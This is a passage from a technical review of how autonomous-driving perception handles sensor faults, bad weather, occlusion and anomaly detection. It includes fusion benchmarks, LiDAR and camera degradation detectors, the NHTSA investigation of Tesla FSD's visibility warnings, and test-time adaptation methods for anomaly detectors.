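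One remedy is to redesign the detector so that the camera has its own processing branch that works without LiDAR data, as in *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022). In tests with simulated LiDAR failures, BEVFusion's mAP was 16 to 29 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

Another remedy is to remove sensors at random during training, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. *MambaFusion* (2026) does this with a probability of 0.15. The resulting detector kept 85% of its mAP after losing all its cameras and 67% after losing its LiDAR.

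To handle the loss of a sensor, a detector has to be trained with that sensor removed. Li and colleagues report that CMT's training randomly hides the camera images. In their tests, CMT had an mAP of 60% with LiDAR alone but only 0.3% with cameras alone. Training on randomly damaged data doesn't always help. In the 2022 benchmark, a detector called MVX-Net was trained further on a mixture of simulated faults. Its mAP rose from 44.3% to 49.1% under camera faults but fell from 26.4% to 24.6% under LiDAR faults.

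*SARFusion* (2026) notes that occlusion and local sensor failures can affect some objects in a frame and not others, while many fusion methods are designed mainly for predefined faults or the loss of a whole sensor. For an anomaly detector, randomly removing sensors during training has the same drawback as training on dense fog, because the detector learns to treat a missing camera as normal and no longer raises the anomaly score when one is missing.

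### Disagreement as an alarm

An anomaly detector can compare two sensors that cover the same area. If the LiDAR detects an object where the camera detects only road, one of them is wrong, and the detector can raise an alarm without identifying the object.

Sensor outputs constantly conflict, which makes anomaly detection difficult. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on nuScenes and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found.

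| Objects | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |

The two detectors disagreed about 31% of the objects in ordinary data, so an alarm triggered by every disagreement would go off too often to be useful. Both detectors missed another 31%, which would not trigger the alarm. Some of these "missed" objects were probably detected slightly out of place, because a detection counted only if it overlapped the true object by a set amount. Both figures depend on this rule and on the choice of detectors.

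A better alarm would go off only when the sensors disagree more than usual. Cao and colleagues also train a model that predicts how reliable each sensor is at every point around the car, given the distance, the direction and the density of LiDAR points. They use it to improve fusion, but it could also provide the alarm's baseline for normal disagreement. The alarm would then stay off if the camera missed one distant cone that the LiDAR detected, but go off if the camera missed ten in a row, which would suggest that it is dirty.

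Disagreement between sensors doesn't by itself show which one is faulty. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests using a model to predict the current scene from past frames and the car's own movement. The sensor that differs more from the prediction is more likely to be faulty. This should work for sudden faults, but it may miss dirt that builds up slowly, because the past frames contain the dirt too.

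### When fusion fails

The benefit of redundant sensors depends on their failing at different times. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR are each blind for 1% of driving time. If the failures are independent, both are blind together for 0.01% of the time, or about a third of a second per hour. If the same downpours blind both, they could be blind together for up to 1% of the time, or 36 seconds per hour.

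In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) tested fusion on camera, LiDAR and radar data recorded in real bad weather. They sorted the recordings by how much of the camera image was covered by rain, snow or fog. The table shows the AP for detecting cars with one of their two base detectors.

| Sensors | Clear image | Partly covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR and radar | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
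| LiDAR, radar and camera | 81.5% | 77.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, with a reliability map | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |

The setup in the first row doesn't use the camera, yet its AP was 18 points lower in the recordings where the camera was fully covered. The weather that covered the lens probably degraded the LiDAR and radar too, although the scenes also differed. Adding the covered camera made results slightly worse.

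The reliability map corrects this by estimating a value R between 0 and 1 for each part of the image and multiplying the camera features there by 0.2 + 0.8R, so features where R = 0 keep a fifth of their strength. To train the map, Park and colleagues labelled whole images as clean or covered and taught the network to compare camera features with LiDAR and radar features from the same place. When they trained it only on detection errors, overall AP was lower than with no map. The map estimates only the camera's reliability, so it can't compensate for a degraded LiDAR.

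The most extensive recent test covers a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of LiDAR fault, each in 100 scenarios. They counted the scenarios in which the fault led to a safety violation, such as a collision or running a red light, but only if Apollo drove the same scenario safely without the fault.

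| Fault | Violations, camera | Violations, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Snow on the camera; rain, snow or mud on the LiDAR | 22.6 | 85.8 |

Three years after the first fusion benchmark, LiDAR faults were still far more harmful than camera faults. The counts, averaged over ten runs, exaggerate the everyday risk because a search program looked for the most harmful version of each fault, but they do show where the system has no effective backup.

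Strong light was especially harmful when it affected both sensors at once, because neither could make up for the data missing from the other. To check the simulations, Tian and colleagues tried to reproduce selected violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of road users. They succeeded in 92% of the cases with strong light on both sensors and 60% of those with a partly covered lens.

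Fusion also can't replace information that only one sensor collects. Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red when a colour fault tinted the camera image red, and yellow lights for green when the tint was yellow. LiDAR measures distance, so it couldn't correct either mistake.

### Hazards hidden behind other objects

In scene occlusion, the sensors work but something such as a parked van or the crest of a hill hides the hazard, so an anomaly detector has no data on it to score. Data from earlier frames helps only if the object was visible then, and extra sensors help only if they have a different view. Otherwise, the car can infer what might be hidden and drive slowly enough to respond to it.

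For a stationary obstacle, the stopping-distance formula gives the highest safe speed. If the car can see D metres of road, then

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a·t

With the same assumptions as before (a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s² in the dry or 3 m/s² in the wet), the limits are:

| Visible road | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 23 km/h |

A car approaching a crest at 58 km/h in the rain, with 30 m of visible road, can't stop in time for a broken-down vehicle just beyond the crest, however good its detectors are. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that recalculates the car's path every 0.2 seconds and checks that the car could still stop in time if a stationary vehicle appeared at the edge of its view. In simulation, the planner slowed the car before the crest, and the car was able to stop for the hidden vehicle.

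Hidden road users that move are harder to plan for, because they can enter the visible part of the road. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places imaginary "phantom" vehicles in the hidden areas and calculates everywhere each could reach within a short time. The planner uses these reachable areas to limit the car's speed, then prepares two paths, one that continues and gains a better view, and one that retreats to safety if a real vehicle appears. The researchers tested the planner in simulation and at real junctions with blocked views.

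A car that planned for someone stepping out from behind every parked vehicle would barely move in a city street, so *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) ranks hidden road users by how much the car would have to change its plan if it detected them. A pedestrian behind a van next to the car's lane ranks higher than one behind a house well away from the road. A planner can use the ranking to decide where to be cautious, but the ranking is not evidence that anyone is there.

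## Detecting that a sensor can no longer see

A car can slow down when its view is poor only if it can detect the problem. A degradation detector is meant to do this whether or not the conditions are familiar from its training data, unlike an input-novelty monitor.

### Scoring a LiDAR scan with and without training

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 LiDAR rain detector learned its score from scans taken in dry and rainy conditions. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud*, from 2023, objects that learned detectors need many labelled scans. Developers would have to collect and label new scans for every LiDAR model, or even after moving the sensor elsewhere on the vehicle. Tests in simulators and rain halls also tend to leave out effects such as spray from other vehicles' wheels.

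The 2023 method has no training stage. It uses the distance, direction and brightness of each LiDAR point, and divides the scan into a grid of small cells. In each cell, it calculates how similar neighbouring distances are, using a statistic called spatial autocorrelation:

I = (N / W) · Σ wᵢⱼ (rᵢ − r̄)(rⱼ − r̄) / Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

N is the number of points in the cell, rᵢ is the distance to point i, and r̄ is the average distance. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how much each pair of points counts, and W is the sum of the weights. Neighbouring beams that hit the same car return similar distances, which raises I. Drops scattered in the air make the distances jump from beam to beam, which lowers I. A cell with a single isolated point gets −1.

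The table shows two invented cells with four beams in a row. In the third column, a pair's weight falls with the square of the angle between its beams.

| Distances (m) | Standard deviation (m) | I, nearby pairs count more | I, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 40, 40 | 15 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| 10, 40, 10, 40 | 15 | −0.72 | −0.33 |

The upper row could be the edge of a car with a wall behind it, and the lower row could be spray in front of the wall. The standard deviation can't distinguish them, but Moran's I can if nearby pairs count more. The paper also allows equal weights, which is a mistake. The differences from the average always add up to zero, so with equal weights Moran's I is −1/(N − 1) whatever the distances are, and the score would depend only on how many points each cell contains. It is unclear from the paper which weights the researchers used in their tests.

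The method then multiplies I by a factor that grows as the points get dimmer:

K = exp(k · max(0, γ_ref − γ̄) / γ_ref)

Here γ̄ is the cell's average brightness, γ_ref is the normal brightness for that LiDAR model, and k is a constant. The scan's score is the average of K · I over all cells, and a lower score means a worse scan. If k is 2 and the points are half as bright as normal, K is 2.7, so an I of −0.3 becomes −0.82 and an I of +0.3 becomes +0.82. By the printed formula, then, dim points that cluster tightly improve the score. Still, the factor helped identify rain in the data from the 1,550-nanometre LiDAR, so most cells there probably had a negative I.

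### What the truck recordings showed

The researchers recorded over 230 hours of data from LiDARs on trucks, mostly on public roads, and scored one scan per second. The weather was clear 93% of the time. They examined the scans that scored below −0.4 and found that about 16,000 contained notable noise, mainly from rain, fog and dust, and about 250 did not. More than 98% of these scans were therefore flagged correctly. Vehicles in the next lane, power lines and plants caused nearly all the false alarms, because they also return few or scattered points.

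The paper reports 82,800 scored scans, but 230 hours at one scan per second gives 828,000. The flagged share is therefore 20% or 2%, depending on which count is correct. 2% is more plausible, since rain and fog made up only 7% of the recording time.

Lowering the threshold removes false alarms faster than correct ones. The counts below come from applying the published percentages to the flagged scans.

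| Score must be below | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | about 16,000 | about 250 |
| −0.5 | over 11,000 | about 60 |
| −1.0 | over 2,400 | at most 2 |

Scans scoring below −1.0 typically show heavy rain or dense fog. The paper recommends a strict threshold for deciding whether the weather is too bad for the automated system, so that light rain doesn't keep interrupting it. The results on real roads are good, but they leave out the noisy scans that scored above −0.4, so we can't calculate from them how much bad data the method missed.

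The method can also miss mud, because it measures noise and a patch of mud that stops every beam may produce none. The formula gives no value for an empty cell. If a program scored empty cells as zero, a completely blocked LiDAR would look healthier than one in the rain. Detecting a blockage takes a different check, such as counting missing returns from beams that normally hit the road a few metres ahead.

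Neither LiDAR method gives the distance at which the sensor can still detect objects. Zhang's score rose with simulated rainfall, and the 2023 score falls as noise increases, but a motion planner needs a distance. If the LiDAR could detect a dark tyre only within 60 m, for example, the planner could use that limit to work out a safe speed.

### What a camera can reveal about itself

Dirt, glare and fog each affect camera images differently. Fog reduces contrast more at greater distances, and a program can use this to estimate visibility.

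Suppose a camera sees two lane markings with the same paint, one at distance d₁ and the other at d₂. By the fog equation given earlier, the difference in brightness between a marking and the asphalt shrinks by a factor of exp(−βd). If the measured differences are C₁ and C₂, then

β = ln(C₁ / C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

The calculation doesn't require the paint's brightness in clear air, because this cancels out. If the difference is 60 brightness levels at 20 m and 20 levels at 60 m, β is 0.027 per metre. The approximation visibility = 3/β then gives about 109 m. The estimate assumes even fog and a clean lens, and it requires markings or other familiar objects at known distances, which may be absent on a snow-covered road.

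Dirt, glare and fog are easy to confuse in images, as the mislabelled glare images in the farm-robot study by Schreiber and colleagues showed. A second type of sensor can help, as in the reliability map by Park and colleagues, but a car with only cameras has to check its images against other images.

### How much time a warning must leave

A degradation warning is timely only if the driver or the car can still respond to it. For a stationary obstacle, the warning must come at least

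t = t_r + v / (2a)

seconds before the car would hit the obstacle at its current speed. This is the earlier stopping-distance formula divided by the speed v, with t_r as the time from the warning until the brakes act and a again as the deceleration.

In this example, a car is travelling on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when dust begins to hide the road, and the car can't detect a stopped vehicle in its lane. The times in the table are assumptions. The detection time is at the upper end of what Cai and Koutsoukos measured for their monitors in simulated rain.

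| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises the dust | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| The system decides to warn and sounds the alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The driver looks up, understands and brakes | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| The car brakes at 6 m/s² | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 9.0 s | 195 m |

For the car to stop in time, the stopped vehicle has to be at least 195 m away when the dust first obscures the view. If it is 150 m away, the driver starts to brake with 30 m left and the car hits it at about 84 km/h. If it is 100 m away, the car hits it at full speed before the driver brakes. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the required distance rises to 270 m.

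The car needs a smaller gap if the vehicle ahead is moving. If that vehicle is travelling at a steady 20 m/s, the car closes on it at only 10 m/s, and the same delays require a gap of about 48 m. A detector that seems fast enough in flowing traffic could therefore be far too slow when the traffic ahead has stopped.

The driver's 2.5-second reaction time matters most when visibility is short. In fog with 109 m of visibility, a car that brakes by itself half a second after an obstacle comes into view needs 90 m to stop, while a car that alerts its driver after the same half second needs 165 m. A car that relies on its driver must therefore warn about the fog before any obstacle is visible.

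A car can detect some conditions before they impair its sensors. If it recognises a dust cloud from 300 m away while travelling at 30 m/s, it has 10 seconds before it enters the cloud. It gets no such warning of low sun beyond the crest of a hill. Developers can speed up detection by lowering the alarm threshold or averaging over fewer images, but the detector will then raise more false alarms.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't show how late a detector's warnings come. A detector that misses the first three seconds of every one-minute patch of fog and flags the rest has a per-image recall of 95%, but a car travelling at 30 m/s will have driven 90 m into the fog before each warning.

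### The investigation of Tesla's warnings

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects poor visibility and warns drivers in time. Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system as part of the change. According to Reuters, this system is meant to recognise impaired visibility and warn drivers to take control.

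NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters. By then it had identified nine crashes, and the number of deaths was still one. In 2024 it had described the suspected defect as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) instead describes it as the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state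 and warn the driver. The new wording separates the warning from the driving, since a car that can no longer see the road can still avoid a crash if its driver takes over in time.

In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, again without adequate warning. NHTSA found that FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead in these crashes or never detected it. The public findings don't include how many seconds before impact the late alerts came. With the delays assumed above, a driver warned one second before impact wouldn't have started to brake.

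The nine crashes don't give a failure rate because the agency started from crashes, so its cases can't show how often the system warned a driver in time and no crash followed. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

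Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes, according to the NHTSA document that closed the preliminary evaluation. The name suggests that the software uses data closer to the sensor's raw output. This could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards in bright areas, but not detail the sensor failed to record because its pixels were saturated. It should help less in fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

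### What the regulator wants Tesla to measure

NHTSA's first questions, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), were about FSD's general ability to perform in poor visibility. In a later request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), the agency asks Tesla for separate intervals that correspond closely to the time budget above.

| What Tesla must report | Part of the time budget |
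|---|---|
| Time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it | Detection |
| Time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage | Decision |
| Time from detection until any alert to the driver | Alert |
| Time from the alert until the system disengages | Driver's time to take over |
| Any braking or steering at or before disengagement | Car's own response |
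| For each crash, time from the last visibility alert until the crash, and speed at impact | Result |

Timing the response from when the obscurity comes into view is strict but sensible. If timing started only when the cameras were blind, a system could fail to respond to a visible dust cloud for several seconds and still appear to react quickly. The agency also asks for data on how fast drivers react while using FSD, which would replace the assumed 2.5 seconds with a measurement.

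Tesla must also report how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A reader could compare these distances with a car's stopping distance. For conditions that vary in severity, like fog, the agency wants physical values such as visibility range. Tesla must list any conditions that the system can't recognise at all.

NHTSA wants accuracy figures for two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks for the alarm threshold, the counts of correct and false alarms and of correct and missed detections, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data. It also asks about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. A higher threshold that stops the car from braking for harmless haze can also delay a warning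 about dense fog.

Drivers may miss even a prompt alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency has asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. Someone watching the road can easily overlook a silent yellow message, so the change could have offset some of the benefit of faster detection.

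Rain is a small part of the investigation. The agency defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear, and a footnote lists general rain and darkness as conditions that wipers and headlights may clear. Rain that wipers can't clear, such as dense spray in the air, could still meet the definition. But the crashes the agency describes involve glare, fog and dust, and its questions about detection distance don't mention rain. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about how FSD's warnings work in a downpour. In the American Automobile Association's test described earlier, which is more relevant to rain, none of the cars warned the driver when water on the windscreen impaired their systems.

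### What remains unknown about the system

The public documents don't establish how much of Tesla's degradation detection system is learned. The agency's questions about training data, confidence values and classification thresholds suggest that at least part of it is a trained classifier. But the agency also asks Tesla to describe the "software logic and/or algorithms" that detect poor visibility, so the system may also use fixed rules, such as counting saturated pixels.

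Tesla's answers could settle this, but the company has kept much of its information confidential. In a December 2024 letter, Tesla argued that releasing its explanation of FSD's features and capability in reduced visibility would cause it substantial competitive harm. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that another response has no public version. Outside researchers can't reproduce the company's analysis of the nine crashes or test its detector on the same recordings.

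Tesla generally maintains that FSD can't drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). It is reasonable to expect some caution from drivers without an alert, since they can see fog and glare themselves, but they can't tell from their own view how well the camera sees. Someone who has lowered the sun visor may see the road clearly while glare blinds the camera. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation behind the camera's cover, which drivers can't notice unless they look at the camera's picture.

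The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also doubts that Tesla's publicity informs drivers accurately. Its July request quotes a post in which Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and another in which its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that FSD "can operate in all conditions". EnergyCapitalHTX's *US safety agency pressures Texas-based Tesla over full self-driving claims, crash concerns* reports that the agency had earlier asked Tesla to make its public messages consistent with its manuals, which require supervision.

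Musk has defended Tesla's removal of radar, writing in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* that cameras had become so good that radar worsened the signal-to-noise ratio. This may be true in clear weather, where radar's coarse data and ghost objects can conflict with a sharp image. The argument is weaker in fog, which radar penetrates far better than cameras do. NHTSA has asked for the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", but we can't tell from the title alone what Tesla's engineers found.

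Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July request. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about individual crashes and driver alerts. The questions about time intervals and the two Vision Failsafe components kept the August deadline. By early December 2026 there had been no report of a recall or of the agency closing the case. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

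## Adapting detectors and alarm thresholds to changed conditions

Developers can try to adapt an anomaly detector trained in dry weather by changing its network or its alarm threshold so that a wet road no longer triggers the alarm. However, the adapted detector may also miss a box lying on that road. Unlabelled images don't show which unfamiliar features come from the weather and which come from an unknown object, so a detector adapted to treat everything unfamiliar as normal will treat the anomaly as normal too.

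### How ATTA adapts to each image

*ATTA*, short for "anomaly-aware test-time adaptation" (Gao, Yan and He, 2023), adapts a pixel-level detector to each image as it arrives, without labels. The first half of the method deals with batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. After training, the network normally keeps using the mean and standard deviation from the training images. Fog changes the features' mean and standard deviation, so normalising with the stored values gives later layers numbers in a different range from those in training.

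ATTA works in six steps:

1. At every normalisation layer, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the new image's features. It compares them with the stored values μₜ and σₜ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ: log(σₜ/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μₜ)²) / (2σₜ²) − ½.
2. It adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p that the image has undergone a condition shift.
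3. It replaces the stored mean with p·μ + (1 − p)·μₜ, and mixes the variances in the same way.
4. It fits two bell curves to the anomaly scores of the image's pixels, one for normal pixels and one for anomalous pixels, and uses them to estimate each pixel's probability of being an anomaly.
5. It treats pixels below 0.3 as known and those above 0.6 as unknown, and ignores the rest. It then adjusts the network's final layers once, to make the network more confident in these labels.
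6. It scores the image and restores the original network before the next one.

In an invented example of the third step, a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in the training images, but a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in a foggy image. One pixel in the foggy image has a value of 8, which is high for that image.

| Values used | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised value of the pixel |
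|---|---|---|---|
| Training images only (p = 0) | 10 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Mixture (p = 0.9) | 6.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Foggy image only (p = 1) | 6 | 2 | 1.0 |

With the stored values, the network treats the pixel as below average. The mixture corrects most of this error. On a clear image, p should be close to 0, so the network keeps using the stored values. These are more reliable than values from a single image, which can change just because a lorry fills half the view.

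The fifth step addresses the danger that adaptation will teach the network to treat an anomaly as a known class. Tent, an earlier adaptation method, makes the network more confident about every pixel, which pushes it towards labelling an unknown box as "road" or "car". ATTA gives likely anomalies their own class and more weight. If an image has 99 times as many known pixels as unknown ones, each unknown pixel counts 99 times as much as a known one.

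This protection depends on the first guess being right. If fog has faded a box enough that its pixels fall below 0.3, the adjustment raises the network's confidence that the box is road. On an empty road, ATTA can make the opposite mistake, because it always fits two curves, and the second may describe only the most unusual patches of ordinary asphalt.

### What ATTA achieved

For their main test, Gao, Yan and He took 30 Cityscapes street images with pasted objects and made a second set by adding artificial fog, colour changes and blur to copies of them. Each change had a 50% chance of appearing in an image. PEBAL, a detector from 2022, learns from pasted objects.

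| Detector | AP, clean | AP, shifted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 19.1% | 10.5% | 24.0% | 100% |
| PEBAL | 92.1% | 57.0% | 1.5% | 97.2% |
| PEBAL, normalised by each image alone | 86.5% | 82.0% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| PEBAL with Tent | 82.4% | 81.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| PEBAL with ATTA | 93.6% | 87.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

The two simpler adaptations also restored PEBAL's performance on the shifted images, but they made it worse on the clean ones, which ATTA did not. Fog caused nearly all of PEBAL's decline, while blur alone had little effect. In a separate test with fog alone, PEBAL's AUROC fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and ATTA raised it to 0.99.

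These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose ATTA's settings on the same shifted images. The results on real photographs are better evidence. On 60 internet pictures of road anomalies, some taken in snow, rain, fog or darkness, ATTA raised PEBAL's AP from 45% to 59% and lowered its FPR95 from 45% to 34%. On the road-obstacle benchmark, AP rose from 5% to 76.5%. Many of these photographs also show unfamiliar kinds of road, so the gains don't measure adaptation to weather alone.

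The simpler adaptation methods can do harm when conditions closely match the training data, as they do in Lost & Found. PEBAL's FPR95 there was 4.8% without adaptation and 4.5% with ATTA, but over 29% with either of the simpler methods.

Another comparison shows the effect of giving anomalies a separate class during self-training. On the internet photographs, corrected normalisation alone gave an AP of 55.8%. Adding self-training on the known classes only, as Tent does, lowered AP to 54.6%, while adding self-training with a separate anomaly class raised it to 59.1%.

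Gao, Yan and He acknowledge that ATTA helps weaker detectors less. With a plain energy score, ATTA raised FPR95 on Lost & Found from 41.8% to 43.3%. It also increased the processing time per image from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds on the graphics card they used, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel 54 m. Newer hardware would shorten both times. Checking for a condition shift only once and reusing the result cuts the time to 1.5 seconds, but the car could then drive into a fog bank with the detector still set for clear air.

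When the researchers let the changes accumulate over the internet photographs instead of restoring the network after each image, FPR95 rose from 34% to 51% or 68%, depending on the order of the images. Successive frames from a car resemble each other far more than these photographs do, so accumulated changes might do less harm in driving footage. But they would also let the network gradually adapt to an object that stays in view.

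Many newer networks don't use batch normalisation, so ATTA's first half doesn't apply to them. The second half alone raised AP from 76% to 85% on Segmenter, one such network, but improved FPR95 only from 19.8% to 18.6%.

### Training for both kinds of change in advance

In *Generalize or Detect?* (2024), Gao and colleagues train the network on generated pictures that contain both unknown objects and changed weather. This training happens before the car sets off, so the network needs no adjustment on the road.

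Training has two stages. The first changes only the function that turns the segmentation network's features into an anomaly score. The second also adjusts the features. Because the image generator sometimes produces content that doesn't match the labels, training skips the 20% of generated pixels that fit their labels worst.

Training on generated weather images can make a detector worse if the training method is unsuitable. Gao and colleagues used their images to train RPL, the detector that adds a small trainable module to a frozen network. Its FPR95 on the internet photographs rose from 17.7% to 21.9%, compared with 16.1% under the new training method. They suggest that RPL got worse because it learns from the frozen network's own labels, which are often wrong in unfamiliar weather.

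The benefit also varies with the conditions. In fog, on the ACDC images with generated anomalies, the new method raised AP only from RPL's 88.3% to 89.7%, and it segmented familiar classes slightly worse. At night, it raised the average IoU for familiar classes from 24% to 35%.

The 2024 method, which prepares for changed conditions in advance, scored better than PEBAL with ATTA on the internet photographs, with an AP of 74.6% against 59.1% and an FPR95 of 16.1% against 33.6%. Both used the same type of segmentation network. Most of the gap comes from better training on unknown objects, since RPL had already reached 71.6% and 17.7% without the generated weather. Preparation in advance can cover only the conditions that developers thought to generate, a limit that ATTA does not share.

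In the July 2026 comparison by Mu and colleagues, the Mask2Former version of the 2024 method still has the highest AP on the road-obstacle benchmark, at 95.3%. On the internet photographs, three newer detectors score higher than its 90.2%, with PixOOD the highest at 96.4%.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on adaptation mostly concerns whole images. Researchers call the problem "open-set test-time adaptation", meaning that the network adapts during use while some of its input belongs to no known class. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) summarises a common approach, which first sorts the images into likely known and likely unknown, then makes the network more confident about the first group and less confident about the second.

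Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why this often fails. The logit for a class depends on the length of the image's feature vector and on the angle between that vector and the class's direction. Training for confidence can simply lengthen the vectors of known and unknown images alike. The invented box in an earlier section had logits of 3, 2.5 and 1. If its vector doubles in length, the logits become 6, 5 and 2, and the softmax anomaly score falls from 0.43 to 0.28, although the box looks no more like a road than before.

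The sorting is also unreliable. On four sets of corrupted photographs, even the best possible entropy threshold sorted only 60–76% of the images correctly, so the rest would get the wrong training.

ROSETTA rewards a smaller angle for known images and shorter vectors for those that are likely unknown. On one set of small corrupted images, AUROC was 0.78 without adaptation, 0.65 with Tent and 0.94 with ROSETTA added to Tent. On ImageNet-C, a harder set with many more classes, ROSETTA reached only 0.57. The ROSETTA paper also adapts a street segmentation network to the real bad weather in ACDC, but reports only accuracy on familiar classes, which rose by a quarter of a percentage point in rain and snow.

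Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, leave the network unchanged. Their method, DART, keeps a running average of the features of likely known images and another for likely unknown ones. The anomaly score of a new image depends on which average it is closer to. If d₁ is its distance from the known average and d₂ its distance from the unknown one, the score is in effect

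d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

If rain moves both groups in the same direction, the two averages move with them, and the score hardly changes. DART's AUROC on corrupted ImageNet images was at least 9 percentage points higher than that of the earlier methods it was compared with.

However, half of the images in each batch of the main tests were unknown, whereas hours can pass on a road without an unknown object. DART always divides a batch into two groups, so on an ordinary drive its "unknown" average could come to represent puddles or lorries. The two averages could also become reversed, so DART regularly compares them with the network's own confidence.

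*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (November 2026) presents a method that bases its use of each image on both the image's distance to the known classes and the network's uncertainty. This should reduce the harm from a wrong first guess. The ROSETTA and DART tests don't measure how well an adapted detector finds unknown objects on a real wet road, so ATTA and *Generalize or Detect?* remain the more relevant evidence for cars.

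### How the threshold drifts

Rain can make a detector's alarm threshold unsuitable even if the detector still ranks pixels or images equally well. Suppose that in dry weather the scores of normal images follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of anomalies have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.645 then gives false alarms on 5% of normal images. The table shows the effect of rain that moves every score by one unit while the threshold stays fixed.

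| Condition | False alarm rate | Anomalies missed | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5% | 9% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Rain raises all scores by 1 | 26% | 1% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Rain lowers all scores by 1 | 0.4% | 36% | 0.98 | 9% |

When every score rises by one unit, the average normal score becomes 1. A normal image then sets off the alarm if it scores only 0.645 above the new average, and 26% of normal images do. AUROC and AP don't change, because the order of the scores stays the same and neither metric uses a fixed threshold.

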